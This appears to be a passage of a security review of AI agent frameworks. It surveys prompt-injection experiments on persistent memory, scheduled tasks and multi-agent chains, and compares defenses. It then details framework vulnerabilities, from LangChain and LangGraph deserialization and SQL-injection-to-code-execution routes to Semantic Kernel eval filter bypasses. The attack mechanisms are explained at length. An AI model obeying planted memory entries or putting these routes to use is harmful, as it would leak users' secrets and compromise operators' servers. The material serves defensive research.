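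The test has 101 attacks across 12 kinds of job, including banking, email and travel booking. The attacker wants an immediate action in 35 attacks, a saved memory in 36 and a scheduled task in 30. The attacker can place text in an email, web page or document once and has no access afterwards. For the memory and schedule attacks, the researchers then ran five new sessions with an empty conversation history. Ordinary code checked separately whether the agent had saved the hostile entry and whether it later acted on it.

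The table gives percentages of all attacks of each kind.

| Model | Memory saved | Acted on in session 1 | In session 5 | Task saved | Acted on in session 1 | In session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
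| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 |

Attacks failed mainly because the model didn't save the entry. Once the entry was in the file, most models acted on it in most later sessions, and the rate barely declined. Whether the model saved the entry also decided the outcome in Motwani's experiment. However, the percentages for the strongest models are based on very few cases. GPT-5.4 saved three memories and one task, so its almost perfect rate of acting on them is based on only four attacks.

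GLM-5 was an exception for memories. It acted on only four of the nine it had saved, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. These requests also made it complete fewer ordinary jobs.

Two features of the setup probably raised the later success rates. To test saved memories, Xu and colleagues repeated a single follow-up request that fitted the planted entry, whereas most real requests would be unrelated to it. They therefore treat their rate for saved memories as an upper bound. Repeating the request also makes a steady rate unsurprising, since the model sees almost the same input each time.

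The other feature is Nanobot itself, which introduces the memory file as standing instructions to apply with "no confirmation needed". Its timer message also tells the agent to carry out each scheduled task exactly as written. A model that obeys a hostile entry is therefore also following the framework's instructions. The main experiment doesn't show how often the models would have acted on the same entries under a more cautious system prompt.

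The researchers tested three defenses that add text to what the model reads, using Qwen3, GLM-5 and Claude. General advice to be careful with saved state stopped every memory and schedule attack on Claude, but Claude's score on ordinary tasks under attack fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. The same advice cut the success rate of schedule attacks on GLM-5 from 40% to 3.3%, but raised the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen3 from 52.8% to 72.2%.

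Another defense told the agents that they could inspect their files and remove suspicious entries, but none removed anything in five sessions. The last defense labeled the saved files as untrusted, which lowered the attack's combined success rate from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude, without hurting ordinary work. Nearly all of that improvement came from agents saving fewer hostile entries. They obeyed the ones they saved about as often as before. Defensive text in the prompt competes with the hostile text for the model's attention, so Xu and colleagues recommend controls outside the model, such as a limit on what one session may write for the next.

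Other researchers have focused on the first stage. Xu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Pulipaka and colleagues that found high rates of hostile memories being saved but did not measure both stages together. A high saving rate alone would overstate the danger of a model like GLM-5.

### Text passed between agents

There is less evidence about text that spreads from one agent to another. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found many tests of hostile user requests and tool results, but few tests of messages between agents. Defenses also rarely cover prompt infection, in which an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent.

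The best evidence for current models is still the multi-CaMeL test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, in which a few attacks got through when each agent had only its own protection. The consequences of such an attack depend on what the last agent in the chain can do. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) reports attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT (another framework for teams of agents), mostly in their default configurations. AutoGen's default team included agents that browse the web and open files, and others that write and run code. In this team, even the output of an agent that only reads web pages can reach one that runs programs.

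*TAMAS* (2025) covers a different danger, in which some of the agents are hostile. Its attacks on CrewAI teams include agents impersonating, colluding with or contradicting other agents. A company that builds all its own agents has less reason to worry about this than one whose agents exchange messages with suppliers' or customers' agents.

### The same model in different frameworks

The most direct evidence about frameworks comes from experiments that change the framework but keep the model and the attack the same. If researchers change the model and the framework together, they can't tell which one caused a difference in the results.

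In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same university information system in AutoGen and CrewAI, with seven specialized agents in each version. They ran 13 attacks on each version with each of five models, for a total of 130 tests. The agents rejected 52.3% of attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. The number of successful attacks varied by model.

| Model | Successes in AutoGen, of 13 | Successes in CrewAI, of 13 |
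|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 |
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 |

Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to how the frameworks pass work between agents. In AutoGen, one agent explicitly hands the conversation to another, which sees the full history and has a chance to refuse. In CrewAI, a central agent assigns subtasks and may rephrase the request, which could remove signs of an attack. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the handoff.

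The results are also weaker than the headline percentages suggest. Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 extra successes in CrewAI, and each combination of attack, model and framework was tested only once. The successes appear to include two cases in which Grok 2 invented the output instead of carrying out the attack. Twelve of the 13 attacks were requests typed by the user. The only one hidden in outside content worked against one of five models in AutoGen and two of five in CrewAI, a difference of one run. The study therefore gives almost no evidence about which framework better resists instructions hidden in a ticket. An earlier study by Palo Alto Networks, which Nguyen and Husain extended, found that most of the risks applied to both frameworks.

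*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference between coding agents, which are finished programs rather than libraries like LangChain. The study tested seven of them, all running GLM-5.3-Flash. In one part, a tool's description included an instruction to take an additional action that the user had not requested. The model took that action in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode, although it received the instruction in both. The researchers suggest that each program's own prompts and workflow affect whether the model treats such text as part of the normal procedure, but they didn't isolate the cause.

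This result doesn't show that Claude Code is less safe in general. People normally use it with Anthropic's models, and the test setup automatically approved every tool call for which a program asked permission, including some that a user might have refused. In another comparison, with four model settings, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the combination of model and program.

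In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to set up software projects whose documentation pointed to an untrusted source of packages. With the same model, which of two agent programs did better depended on where that source was. When it was a server on the same machine, the first program caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs and the second in 9 of 30. When it was an outside website, the first caught it in 0 of 10 runs and the second in 10 of 10. Both differences are too large to be chance. A developer who tested only one case could pick the worse program for the other.

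Xu and colleagues repeated their 36 memory attacks on Hermes, another open-source agent, with four of the models. Successful attacks fell from 19 to 10 for Qwen3, from 8 to 2 for Claude, from 4 to 3 for GLM-5 and from 3 to 1 for GPT-5.4. Hermes includes a scanner for hostile text, but it matched none of the 89 attack files. The researchers think Hermes's larger set of tools made the stronger models more cautious. Nanobot uses Hermes's code for its tool loop, so the improvement probably came from differences in prompts, tools or memory handling.

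Frameworks can also differ in how they pass retrieved text to an agent. Lusk (2025), in *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, tested two methods in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to collections of documents. One document in an otherwise harmless index contained instructions about which tool to use. The agent chose the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of trials when LlamaIndex gave it the raw passages. When LlamaIndex had the passages summarized first, the planted document had no measurable effect.

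If this result holds more widely, Monday's summary would often omit the hostile instruction, so Tuesday's agent would not read it. But the experiment appears only on the author's own site, without the model's name or the number of trials. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, models that flagged injected instructions while summarizing still passed on false account numbers.

The model still matters a great deal when the framework stays the same. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its user's computer, with six models. Across 47 scenarios, which included both direct requests and hidden instructions, the share of attacks stopped ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the model.

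Models also differ in how sensitive they are to the framework. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on rules of conduct for banks, with five ways of organizing the agent and 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-flash-next followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked the work, but in only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the five arrangements differed by at most 1.9 percentage points. The study involved no attacker, and its test for whether the framework's effect varies between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07). But the pattern fits the security experiments, where changing the framework affected some models much more than others.

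### Filters, training and persistent attackers

Filters look for hostile text before the model reads it or check the agent's output afterwards. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested several layers of defense on seven models that answered from retrieved documents. On average, 73.2% of attacks succeeded without a defense. A content filter reduced this to 41.0%, additional guardrails to 23.4% and the complete system to 8.7%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are several generations old.

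*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found no evidence that a filtering layer made a LangChain agent less susceptible to direct injection. A separate classifier for hostile text missed a simple request. Defining the agent's purpose narrowly lowered the attack success rate, but more sophisticated attacks still worked.

A low attack success rate may hold only for the kind of attack the defense was built to stop. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which strong defenses stopped every explicit harmful instruction to a coding agent. Attacks that hid the same harmful content in documentation the agent reused succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time. Nguyen and Husain cite research in which multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that failed less than 10% of the time in automated tests.

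Security advice in the prompt has a similar weakness. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, it helped only with the aspect of a package that it mentioned, such as the version, so an attacker could exploit another aspect. Using ordinary code to check the name, source and version of every package before installation closed most of the remaining gap.

Training makes a model more resistant to prompt injection in many situations, but attackers can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. According to VentureBeat, when an agent operated a computer screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

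These figures also show how attempts depend on each other. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the overall chance would be

1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 79%

after only eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The actual rate was lower, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. That is reassuring for the owner of a hard target, but an average can't tell the owner whether theirs is one. Gray Swan's figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 allowed 15 attempts, and nothing in it shows what would happen after 200.

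Human approval can stop some actions that get past the model. Shan and colleagues added a layer to OpenClaw that classified tool calls by risk and sent the most dangerous ones to a person. The layer intercepted up to eight severe attacks that had passed the original defenses, and the share of attacks stopped rose to between 19% and 92%, depending on the model. The lowest share without the layer was 17%, so approval barely helped in the weakest configuration.

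### Differences between tests

Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers count different things.

| Experiment | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|
| *AgentDojo* | The simulated accounts show that the agent achieved the attacker's goal |
| Rashidi | The attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in a tool call that takes an action |
| Nguyen and Husain | The agent carries out at least part of the attack, or tries to and meets an outside barrier |
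| Xu and colleagues | A tool call in a later session has the attacker's address or another marker in the right field |
| Kan and colleagues | A separate record confirms the exact effect that the attacker wanted |

The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the reported success rate. In one of Kan and colleagues' attacks on Claude Code, the goal was to replace a research note with particular text. The agent overwrote the note in all 100 tasks but wrote the intended text in only 23, so the published success rate is 23%, although the owner would have lost the note every time. Xu and colleagues warn that their check misses attacks in which the agent changes the address or puts stolen data in the body of a message, and they advise using their rates to compare models.

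The route hostile text takes to reach a model also matters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo's four workplaces, using two attack routes, to check whether conclusions about the models' relative safety hold when the route changes. Bagmar and Saraf's reversal shows that such conclusions may not hold even after a small change to one attack.

Nearly all these experiments use simulated workplaces. Hossain and colleagues rated the 85 papers in their review on four qualities, and real-world applicability scored lowest, at 2.9 out of 5. They also counted 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defenses. Simulated inboxes contain few of the odd but legitimate requests common in real ones, so they are a poor guide to how often a defense would interrupt legitimate work.

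Few experiments continue beyond the session in which the agent reads the hostile text. Xu and colleagues ran five later sessions, and Motwani simulated 60. Neither experiment included months of unrelated work, staff changes or a model upgrade partway through, any of which could affect whether an old hostile note still works.

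## Reported flaws in how frameworks save and reload state

In those experiments, a hostile ticket did harm only when a model followed its instructions. Saved state can also do harm through the framework's loading code, which runs regardless of the model's output. Since late 2025, security researchers have reported flaws in the loading code of LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework. In each case, the framework loaded stored data that an outsider had influenced and trusted it as if the framework itself had produced it.

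### Why programs trust what they have saved

When a framework saves a message list, it labels each entry by type, such as system prompt, user message or tool result. The loader uses these labels to deserialize the list, so loading is safe only if outsiders can't write them.

An outsider can control the notes either by changing what the loader receives, for example by breaking into the database, or by supplying data that the framework saves itself and later treats as its own notes. Locking down the database helps only against the first method. Digitally signing each checkpoint has the same limit, because the framework would reject bytes that someone else altered but would sign any hostile data it saved itself.

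The best-known example of this danger in Python is pickle, the language's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle data can make the loader call functions, so opening an untrusted pickle file can run an attacker's code. JSON and msgpack are safer because they describe only simple values such as text, numbers and lists. But frameworks also need to save more complex objects, so they add their own conventions for rebuilding them. The flaws in LangChain and LangGraph were mostly in those conventions.

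### A reserved key in LangChain

The langchain-core package contains the parts that the rest of LangChain builds on. It saves objects as dictionaries, which are sets of named values, and marks each one with a reserved key. The loader builds an object from any dictionary that has this key and returns other dictionaries as plain data.

Ordinary data may happen to contain the same key, so the saving code has to escape it (mark it as data). Similarly, a program saving a comma-separated spreadsheet must put quotation marks around a company name such as "Smith, Jones", or the name will fill two columns. LangChain's saving functions did not escape the key in free-form dictionaries, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a copy of LangChain's advisory in a public vulnerability database. Because of this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, an outsider's dictionary could be saved as data and reloaded as an object.

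Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, describes it as missing code rather than bad code. The damage happens during loading, but the mistake was in the saving functions, which is one reason the flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years.

An injected instruction could reach this path through the model. LangChain stores a model's reply as a message that includes the text and two fields for free-form data about the response. Suppose the hostile ticket causes Monday's model to produce a dictionary with the reserved key, and the dictionary ends up in one of those fields. If the application uses an affected feature, such as an older method of streaming progress updates, LangChain serializes the message and then deserializes it. This turns the attacker's dictionary into an object within the same run, without anyone accessing a database.

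OSV calls this the most common attack route, but the advisory describes no actual attacks, so the ranking is a judgment about how developers use the library. The route also depends on a model producing the right structure, and the experiments on injected text didn't measure how often that happens. An application that saves metadata supplied by its users has the same flaw, and exploiting it doesn't require a model to produce that structure.

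The advisory lists twelve affected uses, including log streaming, a component that manages message history, certain caches, and configurations downloaded from LangChain's public hub. The newer event-streaming method is safe. A developer could in principle check the application for each use, but Cyata considers the library too complex for such a check to be reliable and recommends upgrading.

### What the LangChain flaw exposed

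The most direct danger was theft of secrets. Server programs often receive passwords and API keys as environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. LangChain's loader could replace a marked entry with the value of an environment variable, so developers could save an object without saving its key. This feature was on by default, so an attacker who supplied a marked entry could make the loader fill in a secret.

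If the loaded message then went back to the model or the user, the secret could appear in a reply. An attacker could also obtain the secret without seeing a reply. Cyata found that one class the loader accepted makes a network request as soon as a program creates an object from it, and the saved data could set the destination and put a secret in the request.

The loader had an allowlist, so an attacker couldn't create arbitrary Python objects. According to the advisory, the allowlist covered three groups of LangChain's own packages. Cyata also names packages that connect LangChain to OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. Most of the permitted classes do nothing harmful when created, but the allowlist was not limited to classes that someone had checked for side effects.

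The evidence for code execution is weaker. One permitted class holds a prompt template, and templates in the Jinja2 format can run Python code when a program fills them in. Cyata found no way to trigger this through loading alone. The application would have to load the hostile template and then fill it in.

The official record, OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), rates the LangChain flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability, which fits stolen keys better than a captured server. Shahar Tal worked on the research with Yarden Porat, who found the flaw. On Claroty's podcast *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal described it as remote code execution and said it could affect any LangChain agent that saved and reloaded its memory. The advisory and Cyata's own write-up support a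 narrower claim, that attackers could steal secrets through particular features and run code only under further conditions.

### How LangChain fixed it, and what the fix missed

The patched saving functions wrap any plain dictionary that contains the reserved key, so the loader recognizes it as data. LangChain also changed three defaults in the loader:

| Setting | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
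| Objects that the loader may create | Any on the broad allowlist | Only those in langchain-core |
| Secrets from environment variables | Filled in | Not filled in |
| Jinja2 templates | Allowed | Blocked |

The third change was necessary because the template class belongs to langchain-core and so remains on the shorter allowlist. The new defaults also matter for old data, because escaping protects only what an application saves after the upgrade. The loader would still treat a hostile record saved earlier as an object.

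LangChain's JavaScript library had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-68665. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) reports that secrets can be stolen from applications that turn on the equivalent environment setting.

In May 2026, LangChain disclosed that some of its own older code explicitly set the loader to accept every object on the broad allowlist, so the new default did not protect it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), the affected features again included log streaming, the older event streaming and the message history component. The same release fixed an error in how the library recognized saved secrets, which had let some crafted data through unescaped.

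This second flaw had narrower conditions. The application had to accept structured input such as JSON from an untrusted user, pass it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed form, keep the nested parts intact in the run's inputs or outputs, and use one of the affected features. A support desk that turns every ticket into a plain string before it reaches LangChain would probably not meet the first two conditions. That precaution takes little work and would have been effective even before anyone knew about the flaw, but it would not protect against structured data that a model produces later in the run.

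### A false checkpoint in LangGraph

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how an attacker could run code in LangGraph by combining a flaw in how the framework searched for checkpoints with another in how it loaded them. The attack doesn't involve the model.

LangGraph can store checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application. Each row holds a serialized checkpoint and metadata, such as a user name and a step number. An application can request a thread's history and filter it by a metadata field name and value, such as "user" and "Alice", to show only Alice's checkpoints.

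CVE-2025-67644 is an ordinary SQL injection flaw in LangGraph. LangGraph sent a field's value to the database separately from the SQL command, as a parameterized query should, but inserted the field's name directly into the command. If an application let its users choose the field name, they could change the command.

The attacker could alter the query to make the database return an extra row. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) stresses that this row was never stored in the database, because the query itself created it. LangGraph treated the row as a saved checkpoint and deserialized whatever bytes the attacker had put in it.

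The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, meant that loading those bytes as a checkpoint could run an attacker's commands on the server. Msgpack has no built-in way to represent most Python objects, so LangGraph saved the name of a module, the name of something in that module, and an argument. On loading, it looked up the named item and called it with the argument, which for a date gives back the date. But the loader didn't check whether the name referred to a harmless data type, so a hostile checkpoint could instead name one of the functions in Python's modules that run commands.

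Some secondary accounts link this route to CVE-2025-64439. Porat's write-up lists CVE-2025-67644 for the query flaw and CVE-2026-28277 for the loader flaw, though its timeline once misprints the second as CVE-2026-28227.

### The conditions for the LangGraph attack

An application was open to the attack only if its owners hosted LangGraph themselves, stored the checkpoints in SQLite, and let users call the history function with a filter they controlled. If the support desk's history page offers a fixed menu of filters, and the server accepts nothing else, an outsider can't supply the field name. Porat says LangChain's hosted service was not vulnerable, because it uses PostgreSQL.

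The checkpointer for Redis, a database that many applications use for fast temporary storage, had the same flaw in how it handled field names (CVE-2026-27022). Exploiting it requires the same access to the history filter. Porat demonstrates the full route to code execution only with SQLite.

The attacker's data arrives in a request for the history page, so the attack involves no hostile document or prompt injection. The server would be just as exposed even if the model resisted every injection or a filter inspected every ticket.

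LangChain's advisory for the loader flaw makes it sound much less urgent. According to the advisory's text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), an attacker must be able to write to stored checkpoints, which would already be a serious incident in most deployments. The advisory adds that LangGraph's developers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. LangChain had fixed the SQLite query three months earlier, so that may have been true of systems with the fix. On a system without it, an attacker could exploit the flaw by controlling a read-only query, without writing anything.

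The difference also affects the severity score. The loader flaw has a medium score of 6.8, which assumes an attacker on a nearby network with a highly privileged account. With the other inputs unchanged, the score would be 9.8 if the attacker could be anyone on the internet without an account. Both scores are correct for their assumptions, but someone who postponed the loader update because of its medium score would have been relying on the fix for the query.

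### Partial fixes and related flaws in LangGraph

As Porat notes, fixing the query closes this route to the loader. The loader is still dangerous if an attacker finds another way to supply it with bytes. LangGraph now has an allowlist for types loaded from msgpack, but by default the loader logs a warning about an unlisted type and loads it anyway, according to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*. Upgrading therefore fixes the query, but the loader still accepts unlisted types unless a developer chooses the strict setting.

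Porat also found places in the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers where LangGraph inserted values declared as integers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into a query. Python doesn't enforce type hints when a program runs, so text could get through. LangChain changed the queries to pass these values as parameters as a precaution.

In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) recorded a similar flaw, found by other researchers, in how LangGraph loads JSON checkpoints. Porat, who had also examined the JSON loader, wrote five days earlier that it does not lead to code execution. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), warns that it could if an attacker can change the stored bytes.

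LangGraph's cache, which saves the result of a step so that the program needn't repeat it, also had a flaw. LangGraph had turned pickle off for checkpoints, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026) reports that the cache still fell back on pickle whenever msgpack couldn't handle a value. The fix turned off this fallback.

| Part of LangGraph | What an attacker must control | Whether a default setup is affected |
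|---|---|---|
| History query in SQLite or Redis | The field names in a filter | No, the application must open the filter to users |
| Msgpack checkpoint loader | The bytes of a checkpoint | Yes |
| JSON checkpoint loader | The bytes of a checkpoint | Yes |
| Cache loader | The bytes of a cached result | No, caching is off by default |

The two loaders that affect default setups require the hardest access to get, and the history query requires the easiest.

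### One user's content and another user's session

*The Runtime Is the Bug* relays a report by The Register on a conference talk by Porat and Tal about a flaw in Microsoft's Agent Framework. According to that report, one user's prompt injection could place a malicious payload in a checkpoint. When another user rewound a session and the framework loaded that checkpoint, the payload ran on the server.

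At the support desk, the first user might be a customer and the second an employee who rewinds a shared thread to an earlier point. The employee wouldn't have to be careless, because rewinding is a normal function, and might not even look at the customer's message. The customer wouldn't need to be connected at the time, because the checkpoint could stay in storage until someone loaded it.

Microsoft's documentation calls checkpoint storage "a trust boundary" and tells developers to restrict access to it and never to load checkpoints that someone may have tampered with. This is sound advice against an intruder in the database, but strict access rules would not have kept the hostile content out in the reported case, because the framework itself wrote it to storage.

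The cause is less clear than in the other cases. A ticket saved as an ordinary string can't run on loading, whatever text it contains, so some earlier step must have put the injected content in a form that the loader would treat as an object. *The Runtime Is the Bug* doesn't identify that step. Microsoft told The Register that it had hardened the framework against the attack, but it published no CVE because the framework had not yet reached general release. Tal said on the Claroty podcast that Microsoft decided to overhaul the whole serialization system. These accounts agree that the attack worked, but they don't give developers enough detail to look for the same mistake in their own software.

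Microsoft's current design still uses pickle to save objects that JSON can't represent, both in files and in its Cosmos cloud database. A restricted loader permits only a built-in set of simple Python types, the framework's own types, and any types the developer has added to an allowlist. Any other type makes the load fail. Developers who don't want to use pickle can keep checkpoints in memory, where a restart erases them, or write their own storage.

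Version 1.0.1 of the Python edition made this restriction the default for checkpoints in files, according to release notes Microsoft (2026) published six days after version 1.0. The notes don't mention the reported flaw, so they don't show whether this change fixed it or an earlier change already had.

### The cost of a strict loader

Microsoft's loader rejects an unlisted type, whereas LangGraph's accepts it with a warning. Rejection is safer, but it can stop a legitimate workflow from resuming. Suppose the software company has defined its own type for refund requests and saved hundreds of paused workflows that contain it. After an upgrade to a strict loader, none would load until a developer added the type to the list.

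LangChain's fixes also ran into this problem. LangChain described the new defaults in langchain-core as breaking changes for some uses. After the fix to LangGraph's JSON loader, some checkpoints from before October 2025 load as plain dictionaries instead of the original objects. A framework that lets users resume old work has to read data written by its older, less secure versions, whereas a web server can usually start afresh after a security update.

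A strict allowlist also needs safe entries. LangChain's loader already refused arbitrary classes, but attackers could still use a permitted one to send out a secret. Someone has to check what each type on the list does when a program creates it with untrusted arguments. This is easy for a simple record with a name and a date, but much harder for an online service's client, which may open connections or look for credentials.

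### When the stored item is only text

Cisco's MemoryTrap belongs to a different group of cases, in which text persists in an agent's memory and does harm only if a model follows it. None of the loading fixes would help, because escaping preserves the text and a type allowlist accepts strings, which are among the safest types.

Limiting the agent's tools restricts what a hostile note can make it do, but doesn't stop a checkpoint from running code on the server. For example, removing the email tool would prevent a note from making Tuesday's agent send anything out by email.

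News coverage often groups poisoned memory with attacks that need different repairs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) says poisoned memory shares "the same" flaw with three other attacks from July 2026. One of them involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which started certain tasks when it detected a click but didn't check whether a person had made it. A rival extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's email. Both attacks abuse an agent's access to private data. However, a programmer could add the missing click check, while there is no equivalent check for telling false preferences from true ones in an agent's memory.

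### What a case report can establish

Porat traces the LangGraph attack from the history filter to the command on the server, names the code responsible and lists the conditions the attack requires. LangChain then changed that code. The report and the fix are enough to show that the attack was possible, even without a survey. The evidence in the Microsoft case is less complete because the public accounts leave out part of the mechanism, but Microsoft's response supports the claim that there was something to fix.

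None of the reports measures how many LangGraph installations were self-hosted, used SQLite storage or had an open history filter, so the fraction that met all three conditions for exposure is unknown. If the conditions were independent and each held for half of all installations, 12.5% would have been exposed. If each held for one in five, the share would be 0.8%. The conditions are probably not independent, since small self-hosted projects may favor SQLite.

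The conditions for the LangChain flaw were probably more common, because the flaw affected several built-in features and the old defaults exposed secrets. This is uncertain because the case reports don't show how many applications used the older streaming method, or how many of those let outside text influence the relevant fields.

The lack of known attacks doesn't provide the missing number either. LangChain's advisory for the checkpoint loader says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it, but some attacks would be hard to find afterwards. The false row in the SQLite attack exists only in a query's results, so an investigator who searched the checkpoint table would find nothing unusual. The web server's logs might contain traces, if the owner kept them and they recorded the filter.

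The choice of cases introduces another bias. Porat took part in finding all three main flaws, so they show what one team found in the frameworks it chose to study. Others also found related problems. Porat credits outside researchers with independently discovering both halves of the SQLite attack, researchers at Trend Micro found the cache flaw, and someone at the security company CyStack first reported the JSON flaw. It is therefore unlikely that only one unusually skilled person could find the flaws, and attackers presumably could have found them too. These cases still don't show how common such flaws are in frameworks that nobody has examined.

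The list of conditions is more useful to the owner of a particular system than an estimate for the whole industry. The software company can check whether its support desk uses SQLite and whether the history page accepts field names from a visitor. If both are true, the server was exposed, even if that setup is rare elsewhere.

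## Reported flaws in how frameworks act on model output

A framework can endanger a server by acting on what the model writes during a run, even if it never loads a hostile checkpoint. Some functions run an argument from a tool call as code, open it as a file path or fetch it as a web address. If such a function handles its arguments as though a developer had written them, anyone who can influence the model gains some of the developer's power over the machine.

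Suppose Tuesday's agent looks up notes by company name, and the model takes the name from Monday's summary. The customer typed that name into a form. If the lookup tool pastes the name into a line of code and runs it, the customer's text runs as part of a program on the software company's server.

### LangChain's chains of 2023

Early versions of LangChain included chains, ready-made sequences that put a user's request into a prompt, sent it to a model and passed the reply to another service. One of them, LLMMathChain, answered math questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists LangChain versions through 0.0.131 as vulnerable to prompt injection that could run arbitrary code.

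NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* reports that the company's security testers found this flaw and two others in LangChain. They blame a "naive assumption" that a prompt about math problems would make the model write only code to solve them. The user's text was part of the same prompt, so it could change what the model wrote.

One of the other two chains had the model write web requests, which allowed server-side request forgery. In this attack, an attacker makes a server contact an address they choose, often an internal one they can't reach directly. The other chain had the model write database queries, which allowed SQL injection. Parameterized queries, the usual remedy, would not have helped because the model wrote the whole command, not just a value inside it.

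*LLM Framework Vulns Exposed*, by the security engineer Mori, describes how LangChain's developers fixed a related reported flaw in the database chain. They deleted some code, reworded the chain's internal prompt so that the model would write safer SQL, and made the chain reject queries that change data. Mori also recommends giving the model only minimal database permissions. The new prompt makes a harmful query less likely, but an account without permission to delete records can't delete them whatever the model writes.

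The math chain needed a second repair. Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that the chain used NumExpr, a library for evaluating formulas, and that NumExpr passed unchecked text to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Using NumExpr instead of running Python directly therefore did not remove the risk of executing unsafe code.

PALChain, which also ran Python code written by the model, has the longest history of reported flaws. In July 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) reported that attackers could use it to run any code. LangChain fixed this, but in October GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reported a way around the fix. LangChain then extended a list of forbidden names, but in February 2024 GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) reported a way around that too. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issued an alert about the second flaw, *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain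 Gen AI* (2024), in July 2024, five months after the third was reported.

Between the first and second of these records, LangChain (2023) moved every component with a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental. The move made the main library safer for people who never needed those components, but it did not repair the components themselves. GitLab lists the two later PALChain flaws under the new package.

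### Semantic Kernel's search filter

The Semantic Kernel flaw CVE-2026-26030 was in a search tool, which had no apparent reason to run code that a model could influence. That made it a less obvious place to look for vulnerabilities than a math chain that runs Python.

Microsoft demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with the city "Paris". The tool first discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely their descriptions match the request. To filter by city, Semantic Kernel generated a one-line Python function that compared each hotel's city with the text "Paris", and ran that line with eval.

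The line put the city name between quotation marks without checking whether the name contained one. In a search for the Italian city L'Aquila, the apostrophe would end the quoted text after the L, and Python would try to interpret the rest as code. That search would only cause an error, but an attacker could supply a value that puts working code in the same place.

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger and added a validator. It accepted only a single function expression, rejected any expression containing a name on a blocklist, and ran the rest without Python's usual built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers still used one prompt to start a program on the machine that hosted the agent.

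The patched validator allows a filter to contain only listed elements, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and to call only listed functions. The only variable a filter may use is the record being examined. Microsoft also blocks a set of attributes that lead into Python's internals. GitLab's notice, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), links to a code change described only as blocking dangerous attribute names, so someone who read only that notice might think Microsoft had just extended the old blocklist.

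MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) advises owners who couldn't upgrade at once against using the affected document store in production. The store keeps its records in memory, so many owners may have used it only for prototypes, but neither MITRE nor Microsoft gives a count.

### Allowlists and blocklists

Let D be the set of all inputs that could do harm. A blocklist that rejects the set B is safe only if

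D ⊆ B

and an allowlist that accepts the set A is safe only if

A ∩ D = ∅

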